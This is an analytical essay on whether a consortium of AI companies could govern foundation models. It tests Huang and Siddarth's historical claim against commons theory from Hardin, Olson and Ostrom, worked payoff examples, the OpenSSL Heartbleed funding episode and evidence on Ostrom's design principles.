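# Consortia as a way to govern foundation models: the record of standards bodies, trade associations and peer review

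## The claim that consortia solve commons problems

In their 2023 paper *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project proposed that a consortium should govern foundation models. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A consortium is a lasting body that separate organisations form, while staying independent, to supply or fund a shared good under agreed rules. Huang and Siddarth based their proposal on the history of commons problems, in which each party's own interest leads it to overuse, damage or underfund something that all depend on. They wrote that solutions relying on individual stakeholders are "historically unlikely to work", whereas consortia "have been robustly helpful in many domains". Their examples were standards-setting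 bodies, peer review protocols and trade associations. They made this historical case in three sentences and cited no study or episode to support it.

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan, who had not independently verified that report, relayed the body's tentative name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

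### Foundation models and the digital commons

Huang and Siddarth considered only generative foundation models, which produce text, images or code in response to a prompt. Their examples included OpenAI's GPT family and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Often one company trains such a model and another adapts it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower dataset). Huang and Siddarth thought there might be one consortium for the companies that train models and another for those that build products on top of them.

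In this claim, the "digital commons" has two parts. The first is online information that many people contribute to and most people can use, including wikis, internet archives, openly licensed images and public software repositories. The second is the infrastructure that supports it, including physical equipment such as internet cables, software such as open-source libraries, and institutions such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

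Huang and Siddarth define the commons broadly, by access more than by ownership. They count a resource as part of it if people can use it or add to it with few barriers. The definition therefore includes discussions on Reddit, which a private company hosts, and articles published by the newspaper *The Guardian*.

Foundation models depend on this commons for their training data. Developers collect text, code and images from the web, often with the help of non-profits such as Common Crawl, which maintains an open repository of web pages. They also use judgements that people made there for other purposes. OpenAI used Reddit "karma scores" to decide what to include in WebText, a dataset on which it trained GPT models, so Reddit's users were in effect grading training data without knowing it. Huang and Siddarth worried that the profits would go disproportionately to the developers and that little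 would be spent on maintaining the commons.

Huang and Siddarth also expected the models to damage the commons in two ways. The more familiar is pollution. A model can produce material far faster than people can, and its errors are often subtle. Some of that output ends up on the web, developers gather it into later datasets, and new models learn the mistakes and habits of old ones. Huang and Siddarth compared this to the effect of nuclear weapons on radiocarbon dating, where standard techniques no longer work on samples from after a certain time. As early signs, they pointed to Wikipedia in smaller languages. Material in Scots had turned out to be plainly wrong, and bots had written most of the articles in Cebuano, yet researchers trained models on such pages as if they were careful human writing. Both cases predate the wide use of generative models, so they illustrate the mechanism but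 don't show how large the effect would be.

People may also withdraw from the commons. Those who get their answers from a model may stop visiting the sites that supplied its data, and so stop contributing to them, which earlier researchers had called the "paradox of reuse". Artists and programmers may withhold their work or publish it on closed services that crawlers cannot reach. Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that AI tools might instead lead more people to create things. They also noted that, as of 2023, researchers had studied very few of these risks in connection with generative models, and none of them extensively.

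### Four types of good

Whether governing foundation models is a commons problem in the technical sense depends on the kind of good involved. Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can keep outsiders from using them (excludability) and whether one party's use leaves less for others (rivalry, or subtractability). Paul Samuelson distinguished private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom introduced the term "common-pool resource" in 1977.

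| Type of good | Can the supplier keep outsiders out? | Does use leave less for others? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Food | An hour of computing time on a specialised chip |
| Club good | Yes | No | A subscription television channel | A dataset that only a consortium's paying members may download |
| Common-pool resource | Only with difficulty | Yes | A pasture open to every herder | The server capacity of a free website that AI companies' crawlers copy |
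| Public good | Only with difficulty | No | A streetlight | A published specification for labelling AI-made images |

*Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, and her benefit takes nothing from his. Herders likewise cannot easily keep one another's animals off a shared pasture, but the grass that one animal eats is gone for the rest.

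Huang and Siddarth defined the commons as common-pool resources, which are "both rival and non-excludable". But much of what they put in the digital commons is not rival. A Wikipedia article is still there after a developer copies it, and later in the same part of their paper they referred to "non-rivalrous digital goods". On a strict reading, the article's text is a public good, so the analogy of an overgrazed pasture does not apply to it.

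Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to repair the argument, drawn from Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's work on knowledge as a commons. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but hosting it, documenting it, checking its quality and defending its licence take labour and money that can run out. The content is then a public good that depends on a common-pool resource. Pollution also fits, with a small adjustment, because large amounts of poor material make the whole stock harder to use even though nobody has taken anything from it.

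The repair seems to work, and it changes what a governing body would have to do. A shared pasture needs limits on grazing, while an encyclopedia needs no limit on reading but does need money, editors and some control over what people add. The duties that Huang and Siddarth gave their consortium (monitoring, auditing, standards and shared tools) fit the encyclopedia's problem much better than the pasture's.

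A good's place in the table can also change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that excludability and rivalry depend on the technology and institutions of the time. A website that anyone can copy today becomes a club good once its owner puts the pages behind a login. The owner of a threatened resource can therefore protect it without a consortium, by closing it. Huang and Siddarth counted closure as part of the damage, because a closed resource is no longer a commons.

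Resources that stay open are vulnerable to free riding, which means enjoying a shared good without doing one's share to provide or protect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two kinds of case. In a contribution case, people have to provide something, such as money for a web archive that every developer uses. In a constraint case, they have to hold something back, as when factories limit their pollution or AI companies limit the low-quality text that their products release onto the web. A consortium can handle contribution cases fairly simply if its members are willing to pay a fee. Constraint cases are harder because the consortium must monitor its members and penalize breaches.

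### The argument in premises

Huang and Siddarth named their three kinds of example without defining them. A standards body writes technical or procedural specifications through committees. A trade association is a group of firms in one industry, and it may set rules for its members. Peer review is the assessment of work or conduct by others who do the same kind of work. It is a procedure, not an organisation, so it is relevant to an argument about consortia only where a lasting body of independent organisations runs or funds it.

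Huang and Siddarth did not lay out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to this:

1. Parties acting alone rarely protect a commons.
2. Consortia often have protected one.
3. Foundation models raise problems of the same kind.
4. An early start helps, as it did for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web.
5. A consortium can avoid capture by incumbents, that is, control of its rule-making by the established companies that the rules should bind.

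Therefore the companies that build and use foundation models, and others with a stake in them, should form a consortium to govern the models.

The argument is inductive. Even if all five premises are true, a consortium for foundation models might still fail, but the premises are supposed to make success likely enough to justify trying. How often consortia have worked therefore matters a good deal. The phrase "many domains" fits either a high or a low success rate, since anyone who lists only successes can produce a long list from either. "Helpful" is also vague. A trade association can be very helpful to its members by lobbying for them without changing the resource they all depend on. Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if the consortia protected or supplied something shared by having their members take on a burden they would otherwise have avoided.

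Elinor Ostrom's research is the obvious place to look for the missing evidence, but Huang and Siddarth cited her 1990 book for the concept of a commons, not for the historical claim. Ostrom documented lasting self-government in irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, as Garrido-Merchán recounts. Her work is strong evidence that the users of a resource can sometimes govern it without a private owner or a state in charge. It is weaker evidence about consortia of companies, because the users she studied formed bounded communities that drew on a local resource, whereas an AI developer in one country draws on text from everywhere and may never deal with the people who wrote it.

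The first two premises also compare consortia only with companies acting alone, leaving out the state. If consortia do better, that is a reason to prefer a consortium to no joint action, but it doesn't show whether a law would do better still. Huang and Siddarth suggested public money or taxation if voluntary funding fell short. In early 2023 they thought that companies would most likely set up the consortium voluntarily and that regulation was unlikely, but the historical claim does not support this political forecast.

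Premise 3 holds for some risks of foundation models but not obviously for others. Huang and Siddarth listed seven risks. They tied four directly to the commons: pollution of the information sphere, erosion of democracy, homogenisation of content, and weaker incentives to contribute. They tied economic concentration and job losses to it less directly, through the question of what developers owe the people whose data they used. They did not explain how the seventh risk, unpredictable behaviour from highly capable systems, relates to the commons. Yet this risk is close to the main concern of the body that the three companies now plan, which The Information describes as focused on AI safety. Extending the 2023 argument to that body would require showing that safety is itself a shared good that each developer is tempted to underfund. This is plausible, because an accident at one company could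 make the public distrust all of them, but it is a separate argument from the one about web data.

Premise 4 rests on a single case, the W3C. Huang and Siddarth pointed out that it was founded early in the internet's lifetime, and inferred that a consortium founded while foundation models were still new could settle good practice before problems grew. But founders who start early know less about which practices will need a standard. The premise also applies only while the industry is new. In March 2023, Huang and Siddarth named Midjourney, EleutherAI, BigScience and Stability alongside OpenAI as key developers of general-purpose models, and they expected the structure of the industry to change greatly. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded a consortium in 2027, it would begin with powerful incumbents already in place.

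That makes premise 5 the most doubtful of the five, and Huang and Siddarth also offered the least support for it. They said that any working solution must avoid capture, and that the people who set the standards should therefore broadly represent different interests and not all come from the companies that build the models. They gave no example of a consortium that had managed this. They also expected those companies to supply much of the consortium's money and staff time, in return for useful results and a better public image. The consortium would then depend on members who could stop paying if they disliked its rules.

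## Why parties acting alone rarely protect a shared resource

The first premise of Huang and Siddarth's argument is that parties acting alone rarely protect a commons. Economists have a standard explanation for this, which a small numerical example can illustrate.

Suppose ten firms rely on the same free software library. Each can spend $1 million on maintaining it, and every $1 million spent makes the library worth $300,000 more to each of the ten. Each $1 million therefore produces $3 million in benefits, but the firm that pays gets only $300,000 of that back. The other nine firms get the remaining $2.7 million.

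| Other firms that pay | Net result for a firm that pays | Net result for a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A firm is 0.7 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If each decides alone and considers only its own profit, nobody pays and all ten get nothing, although each would have netted 2 if all had paid. A simple promise to pay doesn't help much, because when nine firms have paid, the tenth gets 2.7 by breaking its word and 2 by keeping it, and every firm can work this out beforehand. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

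The example leaves out competition between the firms, which probably makes matters worse. Huang and Siddarth suggested that AI developers give high-quality datasets to the commons, and expected this to weaken the "moats" that protect established companies. That would be good for the public, but it is a second disadvantage for the company that gives the data away, because some of the benefit goes to its rivals.

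### Hardin's pasture

In the best-known version of the problem, people take too much from a shared resource rather than contribute too little to it. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herders share it. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

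The arithmetic is the reverse of the ten-firm example. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 3 in damage, spread evenly over all ten. A herder who adds one animal loses 0.3 through the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3, ending up 2 worse off.

The idea is much older than Hardin. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) traces it to Aristotle, to a sketch by William Forster Lloyd in 1833 and to H. Scott Gordon's economic analysis of fisheries in 1954. It also describes the Georges Bank fishing grounds off New England, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen by 1989 to a quarter of their 1960s level. Everyone involved knew that overfishing was the cause, but they couldn't agree on what to do. The United States government had already passed laws to address the problem but enforced them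 erratically, so the case doesn't show that a state automatically does better than the fishers.

Hardin's argument depends on some strong assumptions. Garrido-Merchán points out that Hardin's pasture is an open-access regime, where anyone may enter and no rule limits what they take. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* described similar assumptions in the standard theory of fisheries, in which users think only of short-term profit, never communicate and never try to change the rules of access. In a later essay for Econlib, Hardin narrowed his claim to say that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, which leaves open what happens when somebody manages it.

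### Olson and the size of the group

The economist Mancur Olson studied the same problem in unions, cartels, lobbies and other organisations. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will contribute to a common goal only if someone compels them or offers them a separate reward, even if they are all rational and agree on both the goal and the means. Many social scientists at the time assumed that people with a common interest would naturally act on it.

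Group size matters partly because each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the benefit. If a unit of spending costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 3, split equally among the firms, then with two firms each gets 1.5, and either would willingly pay alone. With three, a firm that pays breaks even. With ten, it gets back 0.3, and with a hundred, 0.03.

This reasoning applies only if the benefit is divided. When a hundredth firm starts to use a published specification, it takes nothing from the other 99. If each firm still gets 0.3 from every unit, its incentive to contribute is just as weak as before, but the waste is greater, because the hundred firms are now forgoing a total benefit of 30 that would cost only 1 to provide. Olson also expected large groups to do badly for other reasons, though: they cost more to organise, and their members are less likely to notice whether any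 particular member is contributing.

He called a group "latent" if it is so large that one member's failure to pay doesn't noticeably affect anyone. Such a group needs "selective incentives", which are benefits only for members who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. In the ten-firm example, the reward or fine has to be worth more than 0.7 to a firm. For instance, a maintenance fund might give its contributors early warning of security flaws. A firm that values the warning at 0.8 will pay to get it, and the library will improve as a by-product.

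Olson doubted that an apparently simpler remedy, an all-or-nothing contract, would work. If the ten firms agree that nobody pays unless everybody signs, a firm that refuses gets nothing instead of 2.7, whereas signing brings it 2. But the contract also gives every firm a veto. Each can threaten to withhold its signature until the others offer it a better deal, and if several try this the contract may fail.

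A group has a better chance of protecting a shared resource if it is small enough for members to notice one another's contributions. If one member stops paying, the others notice their burden rise and may stop too. A firm that expects this reaction may keep paying. Olson thought that theory could not determine the outcome in such "intermediate" groups, and Ostrom complained that many people who quote his more pessimistic sentences omit this point.

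Such groups have a chance because their members face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the ten firms choose every year whether to pay, and all of them stop paying permanently once one defects. A firm that defects gets 2.7 this year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps paying gets 2 every year. Paying is then the better choice if the firm values each year's profit at 26% or more of the previous year's, and most companies are more patient than that. But the firms must be able to see who has paid, and each must believe that the others will carry out the threat. The firms can also get stuck with nobody paying, since no firm wants to be the first to start.

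Olson's evidence for the effect of group size was suggestive at best. He cited a study of a large bank in which subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, compared with 14 for those that did not. But organisations may have many reasons for giving practical work to small committees. He also observed that shareholders in a company with thousands of owners seldom remove bad managers, although they legally can. This example is more convincing, because a small shareholder would bear the trouble of a campaign and receive very little of the gain.

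Everyone who copies text from the web or publishes machine-written material there belongs to a very large group. The three companies that plan to found an AI standards body are a small group and can easily watch one another, so Olson's theory gives much less reason to expect them to fail to act without a formal organisation.

### When one member pays for everyone

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. The ten firms in the example would be such a group if one large firm's return from each unit rose to 1.2 while the other nine stayed at 0.3. The large firm would get back 1.2 for each 1 it spent, so it would pay without any agreement, and each of the others would receive 0.3 without paying.

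Under his general test, a member pays if its share of the group's benefit is greater than the cost divided by that benefit. A unit is now worth 3.9 to the whole group (1.2 plus nine times 0.3), and its cost is about 26% of that. The large firm pays because it gets about 31% of the benefit, while an ordinary firm gets about 8% and does not pay.

The nine smaller firms still lose 0.7 each by paying, so the library gets only one unit, a tenth of the money that would serve all ten firms best. Olson expected that a privileged group would usually get some of the good, but too little of it, and that its largest member would carry more than its share of the cost. He called this "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large firm could threaten to stop paying unless the others contribute, but doing so would leave it 0.2 worse off, so the smaller firms have little reason to believe the threat.

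### Coordination problems

Coordination problems have a different structure and are much easier to solve. Everyone gains by making the same choice, and once it is made, nobody gains by departing from it. Suppose two firms want their products to exchange files, and each has to pick one of two formats. In the table, firm A's payoff comes first.

| | B picks format X | B picks format Y |
|---|---|---|
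| A picks format X | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A picks format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms have picked X, switching to Y cuts a firm's payoff from 2 to 0, so the agreement holds without inspectors or fines. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, a firm that breaks an agreement to pay gains 0.7.

The firms may still disagree about which format to choose. If X is worth 3 to firm A and 2 to firm B, while Y is worth 2 to A and 3 to B, each will argue for the one it prefers, possibly for years. But once they have settled on X, firm B will stay with it, since 2 is better than nothing. The same incentive can keep everyone on a poor format long after a better one appears. So an organisation that deals with a coordination problem needs a way to reach a decision more than a way to enforce one.

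This distinction limits what the history of consortia can show. A body that has published successful file formats for decades has shown that it can get firms to agree on a common choice, but not that it can make them pay for something, or give something up, when they would profit by refusing.

### Evidence for and against the premise

Ostrom refuted the conclusion that only privatisation or state control can save shared resources. The users in her cases managed without either, but they made their rules together. Their success is therefore consistent with the premise that parties acting alone rarely protect a shared resource, although her work is sometimes presented as refuting the whole idea that shared resources are in danger.

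Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues built a bibliography of case studies that grew from nearly 1,000 entries to about 5,000. They selected a smaller set for which researchers had done long fieldwork and recorded the rules, the users' behaviour and the outcomes. This was a sensible way to find out how institutions for managing shared resources work. But the cases can't be used to estimate what fraction of threatened resources their users manage to save, because researchers don't choose what to study at random.

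The best direct evidence that parties acting alone rarely protect a shared resource comes from laboratory experiments. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that isolated, anonymous participants took too much from a common-pool resource, and that they took less and earned more when the experimenters let them talk. Standard game theory predicts no such improvement, because talk is not binding. The experiments also show that people may need less than a formal organisation to do better. Companies have shareholders and lawyers, however, so they may not behave as the laboratory participants did.

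Her earliest fieldwork, in California, examined a situation closer to that of firms. Water companies, city utilities and oil companies were drawing too much from a coastal groundwater basin, and seawater was seeping in. They met monthly in a private water association, fought one another in court, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. The users led the effort, but they relied on public courts and public law at several points, so "without the state" is too strong a description of this case.

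Single parties do sometimes provide shared goods. Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to expose flaws. Google said in 2025 that the service had helped projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. Google uses a great deal of open-source software, so, like the firm with a return of 1.2, it benefits from the repairs even though its competitors do too.

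The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many AI developers use for training, and financed it for most of its history through his family's foundation. The theory doesn't rule out such generosity. But some very rich companies used the archive for years while one donor paid for it, as the theory would lead us to expect.

Both examples are exceptions to a strict version of the premise, so it needs qualifying. Parties acting alone tend to supply too little of a shared good, unless one of them has an unusually large stake or an unusual motive. When a single party does provide the good, it also decides how much to provide and when to stop. Huang and Siddarth had a related worry that the best-resourced companies would probably build the tools for filtering data and detecting machine-made text, and that others might not get fair access to them.

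### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

The ten-firm example closely resembles the real case of OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014, about two thirds of the world's active websites ran on the two most popular open-source web servers, both of which commonly used OpenSSL. Banks, shops, governments and large technology companies depended on it.

The project had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its money, wrote in April 2014 that outright donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation earned more from consulting and support contracts, but those customers usually wanted particular features and had little reason to pay for someone to reread old code. Marquess thought the project needed at least half a dozen full-time people.

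On 7 April 2014 the project disclosed the flaw that became known as Heartbleed. It was in a function that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second returns the message. The faulty code did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The mistake had been in released versions for two years.

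Free riding explains a good part of this. Any large user could have paid for a careful review that would have benefited all the others, but hardly anyone did. Free riding can't be the full explanation, though, because the largest technology companies had so much to lose that paying two engineers' salaries would have been worthwhile for any one of them. The users therefore look like a privileged group in Olson's sense. He allowed that such a group can fail if every member mistakenly expects another to provide the good. That seems to fit OpenSSL, since many users probably assumed that somebody was checking code everyone relied on. Google did look, and one of its engineers was among those who independently found the flaw.

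Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced a pooled fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen or so companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The same companies could have given that money at any time before April 2014. The scandal made the danger obvious, and the fund gave each donor some assurance that others were paying too. It is hard to tell from one case which mattered more.

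The fund did not solve the wider problem either. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, took over the fund's work. In 2022 it helped draw up a two-year plan costing about $150 million, towards which companies initially pledged around $30 million. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overstretched volunteer maintainer to put it there.

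In September 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation and several organisations that run public package registries (the servers from which programmers download open-source components) were still complaining of free riding. They said in a joint statement that a few organisations carried most of the cost while most large commercial users contributed nothing. OpenSSL's history supports the premise that users acting separately neglect a shared good. It also shows that a consortium can raise money quickly after a disaster, but it gives less reason to expect one to raise enough beforehand, or to cover the many lesser-known projects that have not yet had a disaster.

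### The shared problems of foundation models

The problems that people want an AI consortium to solve do not all have the structure of the ten-firm example.

| Shared problem | Type of good | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on public web sources | Common-pool resource (server capacity and upkeep) | Dilemma: each crawler gains by taking more |
| Safety research | Public good once published | Dilemma: each developer gains by waiting for others' results, unless its own research also improves its products |
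| Incident information | Public good if published, club good if only members see it | Dilemma: each gains by reading reports and withholding its own |
| Common formats | Public good | Coordination problem |
| Industry reputation | Similar to a common-pool resource | Dilemma: each gains by cutting corners while others behave well |
| Restraint in release | Public good (the absence of a harm) | Dilemma or coordination problem, depending on who bears the harm and how many releases it takes |

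The strain on web sources is already measurable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs that collect material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the requests that took the most resources to serve. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, but bots also fetch obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to AI tools and search engines that answer questions directly. This is consistent with the "paradox of reuse", though a fall in reading does not yet prove a fall in editing.

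A large host such as Wikimedia can, however, protect some of its capacity by itself. It can slow down or block crawlers, and it sells high-volume access through a paid service. Google became the service's first paying customer in 2022. Small sites have less bargaining power, and blocking crawlers doesn't bring back volunteers.

Developers are tempted to let others pay for safety research. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues described underinvestment in responsible AI as a collective action problem caused by strong economic incentives to move quickly. Some safety research can also benefit a developer commercially. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly with safety in mind, and it later became central to making chatbots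 useful. A developer has good reason to fund such work on its own. A consortium would be most useful for research that brings no commercial advantage, such as tests that might delay a company's own product.

A company that reports an accident may attract lawsuits and bad publicity, while everyone else benefits from information that is easy to copy. Liang and colleagues made a similar point about good practice in general, arguing that without sharing, each organisation rediscovers the same harms at its own expense. A selective incentive is easy to design for incident reports because they can go only to companies that file their own. However, the public and the companies outside the arrangement then learn nothing from them.

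Common formats are the easy case for firms acting alone. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, and within five months OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. These rivals adopted it because compatibility served them too. A consortium may still help maintain such a format and reassure users that its inventor won't change it to suit itself.

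Developers' reputations are hard to separate, since the public may not distinguish one developer from another after a serious accident. A careless company saves the full cost of caution and bears only part of the industry's lost trust, so the problem resembles Hardin's pasture. Unlike Hardin's herders, though, companies can also build their own reputations, and the shared problem shrinks as the public gets better at telling them apart.

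Restraint in release is the most complicated of the six. Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data. In 2022 they found developers following very different policies, from broadly open release to publishing only papers. They objected to each developer choosing its policy independently, partly because a single release of an unsafe model could do significant harm. They also saw risk in secrecy, because outside researchers need access to find faults that a developer has missed. A body that simply rewarded companies for withholding models could therefore reduce shared knowledge of the models' risks in order to protect another shared good.

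A developer's incentive to release a model depends on how the harm arises. Suppose each release earns its developer 1 but makes all ten developers, including that one, lose 0.3 each. Each developer then does better by releasing, whatever the others do, as in Hardin's pasture. Suppose instead that the first dangerous release makes every developer lose 3 and later releases add no harm. If the other nine hold back, the tenth would earn 1 and lose 3 by releasing, so it holds back too. This is a coordination problem, and restraint needs no enforcement as long as all ten see the danger in the same way. But if one developer wrongly believes its model is safe, it will release it and cause the whole harm despite the others' caution. Each of the other nine might then as well release its own model and earn 1.

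These figures count only the developers' own losses. If most of the harm falls on the public and each developer expects to lose only 0.5, all ten come out ahead by releasing. They would then have no shared interest in restraint, so a consortium of developers alone would have no reason to demand it.

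## What a consortium is and how one forms

Olson's remedies need somebody to collect the money, check who has paid, and hand out rewards and penalties. A consortium is one kind of organisation that can do this, and it has five features. Its members are separate organisations, each with its own owners and aims. It has rules that outlast a single deal, supplies or funds a shared good, and has a way to make decisions and pay for its work.

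The fund that rescued OpenSSL after Heartbleed had all five, including a steering group that chose its projects. Companies that only sign a joint statement of principles have not formed a consortium, because they have no way to make further decisions or pay to carry them out. A standards body or trade association counts as a consortium if its members are organisations and it supplies something shared.

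### Neighbouring kinds of body

A cartel also has separate members and common rules, but it restricts competition between them, usually by fixing prices or limiting output, so its members gain at their customers' expense. Agreements about research can be hard to classify as one or the other. Economists use the term "R&D cartel" for rivals that set their research budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) explains that standard models predict such rivals will spend more on research than they would separately if much of each firm's work leaks to the others, because setting budgets jointly overcomes free riding. If little of it leaks, they will spend less, because they stop competing in research, which may have been good for their customers.

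Partners in a joint venture own a business together, usually to sell something and divide the profit. SEMATECH, a research body that American chip makers founded in 1987, resembled a joint venture in that it had its own staff and laboratories. But its by-laws forbade it to sell semiconductor products, and its members received knowledge rather than profits.

A regulator gets its power from law and can bind companies that never agreed to its rules. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes firms, regulators and commons by who sets the rules. A firm's rules come from its owners and a regulator's from statute, while in a commons the people affected can help change them. The body that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity grid began as a voluntary council, which utilities founded in 1968 after a huge blackout. Another blackout in 2003 led Congress to provide for binding standards, and the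 council took on enforcing them. Industry committees still draft the standards, but power companies must now follow them.

The members of a treaty body are states. The Human Genome Project is a borderline case, because governments in several countries paid for much of it but its members were laboratories. The National Human Genome Research Institute counted 16 participating institutions in six countries, all of which had agreed to release their data daily.

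An open-source foundation holds the money, trademarks and sometimes the code of software that anyone may use. The Apache Software Foundation admits only individuals as members, so it isn't a consortium. The Linux Foundation is harder to classify because companies pay its dues and hold most of the seats on its board, but many of the programmers who write the software have no connection with any member.

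### How many members will stay

In the ten-firm example, each $1 million that a firm spends on the shared library brings every firm $300,000 in benefits. Suppose some of the firms form a consortium and decide together whether to pay. Either all the members pay or, if paying would leave them worse off, none of them does. Firms outside the consortium never pay but still use the library.

| Members | Net result for a member | Net result for an outsider | What a member would get by leaving | Total gain for all ten firms |
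|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 | 20 |

Suppose each of ten firms can join a consortium and pay 1 toward shared work, and each payment gives all ten firms 0.3. Three members would each get back only 0.9, so they would not pay. Four members would each gain 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop paying and it would lose its 0.2, so it stays. But a firm that leaves a group of five raises its gain from 0.5 to 1.2, because the remaining four keep paying. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fifth member. Four is therefore the only stable size at which the group pays for anything. The total gain is then 8 out of a possible 20, and the six firms outside the consortium get 7.2 of it.

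This kind of reasoning comes from research on environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so each country must find it worthwhile to take part. In both of Barrett's models, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. The same happens in the library example if there are a hundred firms instead of ten and each still gets 0.3 from every unit. The stable group still has four members, but it achieves 4% of the possible gain instead of 40%.

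Repeated dealings may help less than they seem to. If one of ten paying firms defects, the other nine still gain 1.7 each by continuing to pay, so they will be tempted to forgive the defector instead of ending their payments permanently. Barrett's second model repeats the game indefinitely but excludes threats that the parties would later agree to drop.

A firm gains 0.7 by leaving any group of more than four, so full membership is stable if one of Olson's selective incentives (a members-only benefit, or a fine on firms that stay out) is worth at least 0.7. A consortium can usually arrange a benefit more easily than a fine, since it has little power over firms that never joined. States have stronger means of enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and suggested trade restrictions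 as one method. He also warned that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy.

Before any of this can happen, somebody has to draft the rules and persuade the first members to join. Suppose this costs 0.5. The four members of a stable group gain 0.8 in total, so founding it is worthwhile for them collectively. But a firm that bore the whole cost would lose 0.3, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Founding a consortium is therefore itself a shared good on which firms can free-ride. Often a party with an unusual stake or motive has to do the founding, and it can then shape the rules to suit itself.

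### Ostrom's design principles

The membership calculation takes a consortium's rules as given. Ostrom studied rules themselves, and in 1990 she proposed eight "design principles" that she had found in long-lasting institutions for managing common-pool resources. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) assessed 91 later studies to test these principles. They coded 77 cases from the more detailed studies, recording which principles each case met and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They also split each of three principles into two.

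| Principle | Successes where the condition was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource itself has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
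| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. In larger systems, governing bodies are nested in layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

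Every principle coincided with success more often than not, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the eighth. The totals differ between rows because many cases had no information on some principles.

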